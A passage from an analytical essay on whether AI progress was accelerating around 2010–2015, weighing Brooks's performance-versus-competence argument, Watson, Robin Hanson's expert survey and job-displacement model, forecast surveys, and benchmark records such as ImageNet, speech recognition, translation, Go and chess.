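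Farm work took intelligence as well as muscle, so an optimist can't exclude threshing by limiting the argument to tasks that took intelligence. The tractor replaced the muscle, but a driver still decided where to plough. To exclude tractors and microscopes, the argument has to count only machines that take over the decisions as well as the effort. A shoe-shining machine doesn't qualify, but Google's car does for most of a trip, because its computer decides when to brake and where to steer.

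Deciding can become very easy, though, if somebody rearranges the task first. David Autor, an economist at MIT, noted in 2014 that engineers often simplify a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine abler. Levy and Murnane had explained the year before why this works. A computer can take over a task, on their account, if it meets two conditions:

- All the necessary information reaches the computer in a form that it can process.
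- Someone can express the processing as rules.

The rules may be logical steps. An airport kiosk, for example, checks whether the name on a credit card matches a booking, and if it doesn't, the kiosk sends the passenger to the desk. The rules may also be statistical, for cases in which nobody can spell out the steps. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae had software that estimated an applicant's chance of defaulting from factors such as credit history and savings. The company's statisticians used a sample of past mortgages to calculate how much weight each factor should have.

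Simplifying the surroundings makes both conditions easier to meet. Amazon has people order books through buttons and boxes rather than chatty emails, because customers forget titles and misspell authors' names. At a Ford plant in Louisville, Kentucky, robots can fit windshields into cars because the frame and the stack of windshields are always in precise positions. By contrast, a three-year-old can cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl, which engineers found very hard to express in software.

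Autor's point seriously weakens the inference that a machine that does a worker's task has the worker's ability. The robot in Louisville produces what a worker used to produce, but the layout of the factory replaces part of the worker's skill. Anyone who judges the robot only by the finished windshields will therefore overestimate its ability.

It also suggests a better way to measure progress, which is to keep the task fixed and compare how much it has to be simplified for machines at different dates. In 1962 an IBM machine called Shoebox caused a sensation by recognising 16 words. Fifty years later Siri, the assistant on Apple's iPhone, could answer a sports fan who asked for a New York Knicks score in whatever words came to mind. But Siri was still easy to defeat. When Levy and Murnane asked it whether a dog could jump over a house, it listed kennels. Even so, they judged that engineers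 were slowly reducing the amount of structure their machines needed, thanks to faster chips and bigger data sets. Two examples fifty years apart show that machines had improved, but not whether the pace had changed recently.

### Performance and competence

When a person multiplies two large numbers correctly, we infer that they understand arithmetic and can probably handle change in a shop, but we don't infer this about a calculator. Performance is doing a given task well, and competence is the wider ability we would infer if a person did it. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Rodney Brooks (2015) argued that people were confusing the two and so "grossly overestimating" what machines could do. Brooks was hardly hostile to the field, having built robots for decades and run MIT's AI laboratory.

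Dozens of chess programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. They worked by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Brooks wrote that such a program could not explain why one move was better than another, except that it left the opponent with worse options. A human player can describe what kinds of move are good and teach them to others. The program could only help someone practice by playing against them, and it did not know that it was playing chess.

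His other, newer example was a deep-learning program that could label a photograph, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks granted that this was much better than AI practitioners five years earlier would have predicted for 2014. But the program had no model of how a baby is put together. It might have learned to detect patches that look like an eye or a foot without learning where they can be in relation to each other, so it could label a grotesque collage of body parts "baby". It also could not tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up.

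Brooks was right that a correct label alone doesn't show that the program can do everything a person who gave the same label could do. His examples do less to undermine the modest claim that the program has some of the person's ability. Correctly naming what is in thousands of ordinary photographs is part of seeing, even if a program can do it without knowing what a baby is. The abilities he listed as missing can also be tested, for example by showing the program collages or asking it to mark where the baby is. Competence may be a large collection of such performances, as Chopra had said about understanding a book, and in that case machines could acquire it bit by bit. Brooks didn't rule this out. He said that nobody knew how hard the remaining work would be, and recalled that many researchers had been wrongly sure that the older version of the method had no future.

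Defenders of AI can also answer with the AI effect, as Chopra had done against Marcus. In the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a participant repeated a secondhand remark attributed to John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The participant's own reaction to game-playing programs followed this pattern. They had impressed him for two weeks, he wrote, "but only until yesterday", when he decided that they were just algorithms.

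He had reasons, however. He went through the work that goes into a game program and noted who had done each part. People had invented the game, put its rules into a form that a computer could use, and designed the way it judged a position. Computers had tuned the settings, searched through the moves and played the matches unaided. He conceded that the learning and searching qualified the program as "weak AI". This is a fair attempt to work out how much of the ability came from the programmers, much as Lanier had asked how much of a translation came from human translators. The AI effect explains why people lose interest in a success, but it doesn't settle whether they were right to be impressed in the first place.

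The history of chess gives some support to each side. Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. MIRI, which quotes both, notes that AGI still seemed several decades away in 2013, long after Deep Blue's victory. So people did think less of chess as a sign of intelligence after the machines won. But Newell and his colleagues had allowed for this. They wrote that there might be a trick that does for chess what the wheel does for the leg, and that a machine using it might play superbly and teach us little about human thought, though they didn't foresee one. Fast search turned out to be such a trick, so the later disappointment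 looks more like learning than like changing the standard.

Chess is part of a wider pattern, observed by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which machines can imitate many higher human activities more easily than basic ones such as walking. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said that AI had managed nearly everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without it. Nilsson's 2008 lecture ended with a chart, under Peter Hart's name, that depicts AI as a person who gets younger over time: a diagnostician of 40 in 1970, a hot-rod driver of 20 in 2005, and a ten-year-old child at a date marked with question marks.

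Knuth's version is too simple. As another member of Grace's group objected, mathematical research and programming need neither eyes nor hands, and in 2014 machines had taken over neither. The pattern is still strong enough to undermine the first step in the optimists' argument, because the amount of thought a task takes a person is a bad measure of how much a machine needs to do it.

### Watson

Watson's 2011 victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* shows how hard it can be to say where an ability lies. Each clue is a statement describing a person or thing that contestants have to name. In 2010, project leader David Ferrucci and his colleagues explained how Watson did this.

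Watson first worked out what sort of answer the clue called for, such as a city or a person. It then ran many searches through a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts to collect possible answers, often hundreds of them. It looked for further evidence on each candidate, and many separate programs scored that evidence in different ways. One program might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether the candidate was the right kind of thing. Watson combined the scores into a single level of confidence, using weights learned from old questions with known answers, and pressed the buzzer only if that confidence was high enough.

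One of IBM's examples was a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. If the search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974," a scorer that counts matching words can't distinguish between the two men, because both names are in the sentence. A scorer that compares grammatical roles ranks Nixon higher, because the clue is about the person who received the pardon. Comparing roles involves much more than looking up words, but it doesn't require knowing what a pardon is for.

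On Jeopardy!, Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about Chicago's two airports, even though the category was "U.S. Cities". Adams and colleagues note that any frequent flier in the country could have answered correctly. They also point out that using the technology for insurance or call centres would take significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data, which they compare to performing brain surgery on somebody before every new kind of task.

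When Grace asked her group in September 2014 which demonstrations had changed their expectations, one reader cited Watson. This reader was surprised that it could handle indirect questions that would confuse many people, but still thought it as brittle and narrow as Deep Blue. A reader called SteveG wrote that Watson and driverless cars showed that a team of AI engineers with enough time could probably beat the best human expert at a much wider variety of tasks than people had thought. He said that what such teams could do had "risen dramatically" since he first studied AI, and that he no longer knew which narrow project would stump a really good team. He thought school admission tests and IQ tests looked fairly similar to *Jeopardy!*.

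Another reader, NxGenSentience, thought Watson's win meant "almost nothing". He had once tried to write an expert system himself, and he argued that such systems had existed for decades and that a big team with unlimited hardware and a large budget could handcraft a system to win a game of trivia. He called Watson a "billion dollar stunt" but didn't say where the figure came from.

The two agreed that Watson was narrow and that many people had worked on it. SteveG's claim was about the team, so Watson's narrowness doesn't count against it. NxGenSentience's objection about the budget was better, because if IBM had merely spent more than anyone before, the win would be little evidence of progress in AI. To judge that, we would need to know what the same money could have bought in 1990, and nobody in the discussion tried to find out. His comparison with expert systems is weaker, because Watson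 found its candidate answers in ordinary text and learned from past questions how much to trust each kind of evidence. He also said that self-awareness, compassion or a fear of death would have impressed him, but a list of paid work done by machines, however long, is little evidence of any of these.

### The version that survives

SteveG's reading suggests how to repair the argument. It should depend less on whether a task took intelligence from people than on whether informed people had said, before anyone built the machine, why they expected the task to be hard to automate. The machine should also make the decisions itself and do the task in surroundings at least as untidy as those in which earlier machines had failed. If it does, engineers can build something they couldn't build before, whether or not we call it intelligent.

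Many of the items on Sachs and Kotlikoff's list fail this test, and so does the robot in Louisville. Speech recognition passes, since people had to arrange much less for Siri than for Shoebox. Image labelling passes on the word of Brooks, who had no wish to exaggerate its abilities. Google's car passes only in part, because it relied on maps and a person in the driver's seat. A few cases like these are enough to refute the claim that AI's abilities had stopped improving, and they are stronger evidence against it than a much larger number of kiosks would be.

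These examples are much weaker evidence about how fast AI was progressing. Levy and Murnane's forecast failed within six years, but one failed forecast may only mean that the forecasters were too cautious. The examples also don't show that a general machine was getting closer. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* includes an essay from early 2015 in which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan list the usual successes, from flying planes to approving loans, and then warn that such machines "don't think like us at all". They worried that people could not tell when a machine had reached a part of the problem it handled badly. A person who has learned one job can usually learn the next, and will often notice when things are going wrong. Watson needed engineers to adapt it to new jobs and to notice its mistakes. No one had yet built Nilsson's educable system, which could be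 taught any of the thousands of jobs on his list.

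## The case that progress was slow and steady

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, accepted that machines were improving but denied that they were improving any faster than before. In a discussion that Econlib (2011) quotes, he said that automation had advanced steadily for many decades and that "we'll continue to slowly chip away" at the jobs people do.

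Arnold Kling, the economist who wrote the Econlib post, questioned this because growth that follows an S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and near the bottom it can look like a straight line for quite a while. Hanson replied in the comments that he did expect "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, but that it wasn't close. They therefore disagreed about where on the curve the world stood in 2011, and decades of steady automation couldn't settle the question because they were consistent with both views.

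Hanson thought computers themselves were improving quickly. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades and that algorithms, the methods programs use to solve problems, had improved at a similar rate. On one production-planning benchmark, calculations became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with faster processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But he argued separately that these gains were bringing machines closer to human ability only slowly, and that machines were taking over jobs slowly.

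### Twenty years in one field

In August 2012 Hanson presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, 21 years after he had spoken at the field's main conference. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought only 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson, who knew how hard the problem was, called this "actually pretty impressive".

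He guessed that research on reasoning with probabilities, the area he knew best, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he thought it had even slowed down, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* grew into an informal survey as he put the same question to experts he met elsewhere:

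In your field as people conceived of it twenty years ago, what share of the distance from its abilities then to human-level abilities have researchers covered since? Has the pace changed noticeably?

The part about how people had conceived of the field guards against a bias. Anyone looking back can find a topic in which machines have done brilliantly and call it a field. Hanson spelled out this condition only in October 2013, though, so some of the earlier respondents may have answered a looser question. These are the answers he had recorded by January 2015:

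| Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not recorded |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None noticed |
| Timothy Meese (2014) | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Margaret Boden (2015) | No particular field | 5% | Not recorded |
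| Hanson and a few others (2012) | Reasoning with probabilities | 5–10% | None noticed |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| Francesca Rossi (2015) | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years earlier | Not recorded |

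Most of the answers are between 5 and 10%, and only Dollar, whose field was one of the two slowest, had seen progress speed up. The table contradicts Deutsch's claim that there had been no progress at all, at least for people who accept that a field can be partway to human ability.

Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, gave Hanson no percentage of his own but agreed with Cardie, who had put progress in language at 20%. Norvig also said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. A field can be far from human ability and still have just become useful, which helps explain why Hanson and the economists who toured technology companies formed such different impressions of the same machines.

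### From a percentage to a date

Hanson turned these answers into a forecast by assuming a constant pace. If a field covers a share *p* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*p* years, of which 20 have gone:

years left = 20/*p* − 20

At 10% that leaves 180 years, and at 5% it leaves 380. In 2012 Hanson concluded more loosely that, if the pace held, human-level machines were probably at least a century away, and perhaps "a great many centuries". In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015), a review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, he estimated that the typical field would take two to four centuries. He argued that a machine with broad human-level ability would take longer, because it would probably need to reach that level in most fields, including the slow ones.

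The result depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every decade, a field that has covered 10% of the distance in two decades covered about 3.3% in the first and 6.7% in the second. In the next three decades it would cover 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, which add up to slightly more than the remaining 90%, so it would arrive in about 30 years instead of 180. A field that had covered only 5% would need about 39 years instead of 380.

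Hanson could answer that most of his respondents had noticed no such doubling. But it would have been easy to miss, since it is the difference between 3.3 and 6.7 points on an undefined 100-point scale. The doubling might also have begun only in 2012. In that case, the respondents could have been right about the past and the forecast still wrong by centuries. After two decades at a constant pace, a doubling every decade would bring the faster field to 100 in 38 years and the slower one in 48.

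### How far to trust the veterans

The sample was small and haphazard. Even by 2017 Hanson had asked only about 15 people, at conferences, workshops and private events. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) describes the participants as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Hanson asked them in conversation, and their answers tended to agree with the one he had already published. One of the ten rows above comes from a researcher who studied human vision.

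The respondents also didn't measure progress on the same scale. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Faltings thought machines had surpassed people at this twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that field had come 10% of the way to human-level ability. Unless the two fields differ far more than their names suggest, the two researchers meant different things by human-level ability.

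A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that research progress, unlike distance, has no standard unit. If intelligence consists of a vast number of tricks that are about equally hard to find, it makes sense to say that researchers have found a tenth of them. But if it depends on a few deep laws, a field might look 5% finished until somebody discovers the missing one. Hanson holds the first view. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, he argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements and that minds are smart because they contain many tools, none of them fully general. His straight-line extrapolation relies on this theory of intelligence as well as on the survey.

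Later answers also look different from the early ones. In July 2015 David Kelley, an expert in big data analysis, reported 5% progress, with acceleration only in the last two or three years. In April 2016 Henry Kautz put language at 10%, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five years, and that July Jeff Legault gave much the same account of robotics. The introduction to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* still says that only one respondent saw acceleration. That was true in January 2015, but the survey's table now lists four. Three later respondents are too few to establish a trend, but they all placed the acceleration after about 2010, so a twenty-year average would largely hide it.

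AI Impacts put a similar question to many more people in 2016, asking machine-learning researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered since they joined it. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extended each answer in a straight line, as Hanson had done. The median result was 36 years from 2020, whereas Hanson's sample gave 372. Two thirds of the researchers said progress in their field was accelerating.

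Hanson objected that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts had eight such people, and their median was 142 years, compared with 24 for researchers with less than ten years' experience. Acceleration would produce some gap of this kind, because newcomers have seen only the fast years. In the field described above, whose pace doubles every decade, someone with twenty years' experience would calculate 180 more years, and someone with five would calculate about 115. The actual gap was much wider. Either the recent acceleration was much sharper than in that example or newcomers were too easily impressed, but a sample of eight veterans is too small to determine which.

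### Ask for a year and the answer changes

Researchers who had to name a year expected human-level AI far sooner than Hanson's arithmetic implied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four groups, in which 170 of 549 people replied. They were asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median years they gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

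People who had attended two conferences on AGI, and who could be expected to be keen on the idea, sent 72 of the replies. Their median year for the 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other three groups. One of those groups was the hundred most-cited living AI authors, of whom 29 replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also stayed away, so they pressed 28 of the people who hadn't answered. Only three then replied, too few to show whether the worry was justified.

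These dates have weaknesses. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems rash and a later one overconfident. He roughly estimated from past forecasts that the median date had moved about a year later each year. Most surveys of this kind agreed on a date between 2040 and 2050, but AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* attributes this agreement mostly to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions.

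In January 2015, Katja Grace compared the two kinds of answer and listed nine possible reasons for the conflict, without choosing between them (*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace, 2015). Hanson's own explanation is one of the nine. People who forecast a project from its details, which psychologists call taking the inside view, tend to badly underestimate how long it will take. Forecasts based on the record of similar cases, called the outside view, are usually more accurate. People who name a year for human-level AI may be taking the inside view, whereas reports of progress over the past twenty years provide the record needed for an outside view.

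Hanson added in the 2019 interview that people use simple theories to think about remote, abstract things and forget the messy details. Most people expect to have a happy marriage, he said, but are less sure whether their current relationship will last through next week. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem knows exactly what remains unsolved. He also noted that people gave much later dates for most workers losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything.

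Some of Grace's other reasons favour the earlier dates. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving fields to produce human-level AI, so slow progress in robotic grasping need not delay it. They may also know of some reason to expect acceleration, or they may not count steady exponential growth as acceleration. A researcher whose field covered twice as much ground each decade as in the last might sincerely tell Hanson that the pace hadn't changed, and still predict human-level AI around 2045. With the doubling calculated above, the veterans' 5 to 10% implies arrival dates of about 2042 to 2051, almost exactly the range that Müller and Bostrom's groups gave.

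The 2016 survey provides a partial test, because it asked the same researchers both for direct forecasts and about past progress. Their direct forecasts had a median of 40 years, or 2056, the same year AI Impacts had calculated from their reports of past progress. Other ways of asking for a date in that survey gave less consistent results, so some of the agreement may be luck. Still, asking about the past didn't by itself produce forecasts of several centuries. Hanson's figure depended heavily on whom he asked and when. His veterans' reports are still decent evidence that progress was slow before about 2010, but they had no special knowledge that it would stay slow.

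### Fast machines and slow job losses

Hanson's argument about jobs doesn't depend on the survey. Around 1983, an article on AI helped persuade him to leave a physics doctorate for a job at Lockheed. He later decided he had been caught up in one of the booms that come every few decades, and in November 2014 he thought he was watching another. Enthusiasts said that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data made this time different. Hanson replied in *This Time Isn't Different* that most earlier booms had all three too, and that machines had kept displacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate.

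He explained the slow rate with a simple model. Each job has a threshold, the level of ability a machine needs to replace the person doing it, and these thresholds may differ hugely. Suppose one job needs a machine a thousand times as able as today's, another a million times and a third a billion times. Each threshold is a thousand times the one before, so a machine whose ability doubles at regular intervals passes them one at a time, with equal gaps between them.

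With numbers, the model works as follows. If ability doubles every two years, it rises by about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, since a doubling is 0.30 of a factor of ten. Then:

share of jobs displaced each year = 0.15 / (orders of magnitude over which the thresholds spread)

If the thresholds are spread evenly over twelve orders of magnitude, machines that improve by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year would take 0.15/12, or about 1.25%, of the original jobs each year. They would need 80 years to take all of them, during which their ability would grow a trillionfold. If the thresholds fall within two orders of magnitude, machines improving at the same rate would take about 7.5% of the jobs each year and all of them in about 13 years.

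This argument answers the view that exponential progress in computing must bring exponential disruption, but it depends on how the thresholds are actually distributed, which Hanson had not measured directly. He inferred that they were spread evenly, with no big clump just ahead, because computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while job displacement "has held pretty steady". But the past record covers only the thresholds that machines have already passed. If half of all jobs were spread evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude and the other half were bunched in the top two, machines would displace about 0.6% of jobs a year for 66 years. The rate would then jump to 4.4%, with no warning in the earlier record.

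There was some reason to suspect such a clump. Hanson conceded in *Lognormal Jobs*, another post on his blog, that clumps would produce bursts and lulls. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that many jobs depend on perception and control of the body, which occupy a large part of the human brain. If computing power is the obstacle, these jobs may all become automatable at about the same time, perhaps within a decade. The reply was that real jobs vary widely in what they require and that most probably use much less than a whole brain, but this is a guess about the fact in dispute. The example of the three-year-old who picks an apple out of a bowl makes the reader's worry more plausible, since many jobs couldn't be automated until machines had that kind of skill.

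Hanson's companion post also weakens the claim that displacement should be constant. It assumes that the thresholds follow a bell curve, with most jobs near the middle of the scale. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, displacement would look steady only for a while, because its rate would climb from about 0.3% of jobs a year to 2% over the 40 years before machines reached the middle.

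The evidence that progress had been steady was partly an impression. Hanson wrote in his review of Ford's book that he would like to see a time series of the rate at which automation had displaced jobs, which means he didn't have one. A commenter on his November Overcoming Bias post cited a chart in which nineteenth-century American farm employment falls without sudden drops. A reader who had worked on warehouse software showed how a smooth total can hide sudden changes. Workers who collect orders spend about 80% of their time walking, so a warehouse that buys robots to carry the shelves can dismiss most of them at once. Warehouses switch one by one, so national employment in these jobs declines gradually.

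The model also treats ability as a single quantity that grows with computing power. Muehlhauser found that most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the main obstacle. A missing method could keep AI from doing a thousand different jobs, and finding it could make them all possible at once.

Hanson backed his view with money. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (Hanson, 2014), he reported staking $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of American income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. He won that bet. He also offered 20-to-1 odds that computers and electronics would not exceed 5% of the American economy, up from 1.56% in 2012. But AI progress could have sped up a great deal without crossing either threshold, because both would have required an economic upheaval.

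### Where the three views part

By the end of 2014, the sceptics, the optimists and Hanson disagreed about whether measured ability was rising and whether the rise was speeding up, though they could have agreed about what Watson or Google's car did on a given day. Russell saw rapid acceleration, Hanson saw steady progress, and Deutsch saw none in the one ability he cared about. Scores on the same test in different years could show whether Russell or Hanson was right about any ability that had been tested, but Deutsch would not have accepted them as evidence.

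The two sides also disagreed about whether doing a task shows ability. The optimists' argument depended on this being true at least some of the time, while Levesque and Brooks had shown how a machine can get the right answer without the understanding we would assume a person had. Hanson let his respondents judge what counted as human-level, which is one reason their percentages are hard to compare.

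The remaining dispute is whether jobs data can show how fast machines are improving or how able they have become. Hanson used such data to argue that little had changed, while the optimists used it to argue that a lot had. But in Hanson's model, yearly job losses could double because machines had begun to improve twice as fast, or because they had reached a stretch where the thresholds lie closer together. A slow, constant job loss of 1.25% a year is also compatible with machines becoming a trillion times more able.

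## What the tests of 2010 to 2014 measured

By the end of 2014, there were already some scores from repeated tests that could settle the dispute between Russell and Hanson. The best series came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising what is in a photograph.

### The ImageNet challenge

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The program then had to label new photographs whose categories the organisers kept secret.

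Each photograph had only one official label, although many showed several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a program limited to one label could be marked wrong for correctly answering "apple". The organisers therefore let programs give five labels for each photograph and accepted the answer if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five labels matched.

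| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Share of the previous year's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Deep network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | Deep network | 6.7% | 43% |

Until 2012, researchers hand-designed the procedures that detected edges, textures and colours, and trained only the last step, which turned these features into a label. The Toronto team instead trained a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable weights directly on the pixels. Jordan had traced this idea to an earlier wave of research, but the team had far more photographs and used fast graphics chips for the arithmetic.

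The runner-up in 2012, which used the older approach, had an error of 26.2%. Xerox's laboratory, the winner in 2011, entered again with partners and had an error of 27.1%. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so a difference of one point between 2011 and 2012 means little. But that change can't explain the ten-point gap between the winner and the runner-up in 2012, because both were tested on the same categories. Anyone following only the older methods would have seen a stall that year.

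By 2013 most teams used deep networks. The contest drew 24 teams that year, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. The photographs and categories stayed the same from 2012 on, so the error rates of 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014 are directly comparable, though many more people were working on the problem by 2014.

Russakovsky and colleagues also tested two people, and their results show that "human-level" performance depends heavily on who is tested. One practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, at about a minute each, with an error of 5.1%. Google's program had an error of 6.8% on the same pictures. The other person practised on only 100 and had an error of 12.0% on a smaller set, where the program's was 5.8%. The better labeller most often made mistakes on similar kinds of animal, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog among the categories. The program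 had more trouble than this labeller did with thin objects, filtered photographs, sketches and plush toys. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, just below the better labeller's, but warned that machines had not overtaken human vision in general.

One of Brooks's complaints was that a program can name an object correctly without being able to locate it. The organisers tested location separately by having programs draw a box around the object as well as name it. The winner's error rate on that task was 42.5% in 2011 and still 25.3% in 2014.

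Finding every object in a cluttered picture was harder still. The organisers scored this from 0 to 100, with penalties for missed objects and false alarms, and the best score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Some of the gain came from extra training pictures. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program rose from 22.6 to 26.3 when it was trained on the larger 2014 collection, and the university's improved program reached 32.0. The best results for each category ranged from 92.7 for butterflies to 8.0 among the hardest objects, which included lamps, backpacks and nails.

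### Speech, faces, translation and Atari

Speech recognition had looked much more like a stall. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a study for MIRI, cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who argued in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20 to 50%. For programs that transcribed broadcast news, error rates had fallen by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the amount of training speech doubled. Moore extrapolated this trend in 2003 and calculated that the programs would need between 600,000 hours (about 68 years) and 10 million hours of speech to make no errors.

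In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto team, and colleagues from several laboratories reported results from speech recognition systems that used a deep network to identify speech sounds. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the deep network cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Moore's plateau had been real, but it applied only to one family of methods.

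Face matching nearly reached the human score on its usual test in 2014. DeepFace, a deep network from Facebook, correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 97.35% of pairs, compared with 97.53% for people. The photographs came from news stories about well-known people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would handle blurred security footage. Funding in this area had also grown. Grace notes that the American Defense Department's yearly spending on biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies, roughly doubled from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011.

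Translation researchers used the BLEU score, which measures how many of the words and short phrases in a program's output also appear in translations by people. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used a deep network to translate English into French and scored 34.8. A conventional phrase-matching system scored 33.3, and the best conventional system scored 37.0. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, mostly in Montreal, came close to a conventional system with a network that learned which words of the original to give the most weight as it produced each word of the translation.

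The conventional translation systems had two decades of engineering behind them, with separate steps for translating words, matching them up and putting them in order. A single network now did all of this about as well at almost the first attempt. BLEU scores alone would have shown little sign of this progress.

In 2013, DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, presented a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat earlier learning programs on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each, so a network that had learned one game could not play another.

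### Go, robots and common sense

Programs that play Go, the East Asian board game, improved much more evenly. Players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker side may place on the board before the game starts. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, though progress was less steady over shorter periods. In a prize challenge against strong teenage players, the programs' record improved from a 17-stone handicap to 13 in one year, and at another time it didn't improve for three years.

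In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. If programs had improved by one stone a year from there, they would have caught up with professionals around 2018, about two years later than AlphaGo did.

Robots had no comparable record. In December 2013 DARPA held trials in Florida for robots that might help after a disaster. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, such as climbing a ladder, opening doors and closing valves. They had half an hour for each task, and people guided the robots from a distance. A robot from the Japanese company Schaft won with 27 of 32 points, and three teams scored nothing. The robots did poorly by human standards, but nobody had run the same trial before, so the results couldn't show how fast robots were improving. The best evidence on that was still the opinion of people like Aaron Dollar, who had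 told Hanson that progress in robotic grasping was very slow but speeding up.

There was even less evidence about common sense, because nobody had yet held a contest with Winograd schemas. The nearest substitute is a set of older language tasks, on which progress had been slow. Ernest Davis, who helped design the schemas, described a common pattern in an email that Grace quotes. A trivial rule does surprisingly well at first. For example, a program that assumes every pronoun refers to the nearest possible noun is right 75 to 80% of the time. A moderate amount of work then brings a clear improvement, and a huge amount of data and tuning brings a little more, after which "things get really tough".

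Davis's example was software that extracts facts from news stories. In 1979 a program by a single graduate student got about 40% of the facts right in stories about earthquakes and a few other subjects. Davis thought systems 35 years later scored in the mid-60s in percent, though he warned that the two figures came from very different tests. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence also improved slowly, from a reported accuracy of 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. If those figures are even roughly comparable, researchers took sixteen years to remove a third of the errors, about the share that ImageNet's winners removed in a single year.

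Davis allowed for exceptions, and the one he named was Hinton's success in image recognition.

### Better programs or faster computers

Grace mainly wanted to know how algorithms improve, which required separating the effect of better programs from that of faster computers. The six areas were logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Grace gathered existing records from contests and benchmarks. Some came from tests of old and new programs on the same machine. For others, Grace estimated how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and attributed the rest to the software.

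Chess shows how difficult it is to separate software gains from hardware gains. The best programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. On equal hardware, a later version of the program Rybka rated about 200 points higher than the 2006 version, so software clearly mattered. But on a Swedish rating list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the people who kept the list moved to a faster computer and added a much stronger new version of Rybka. The list alone isn't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

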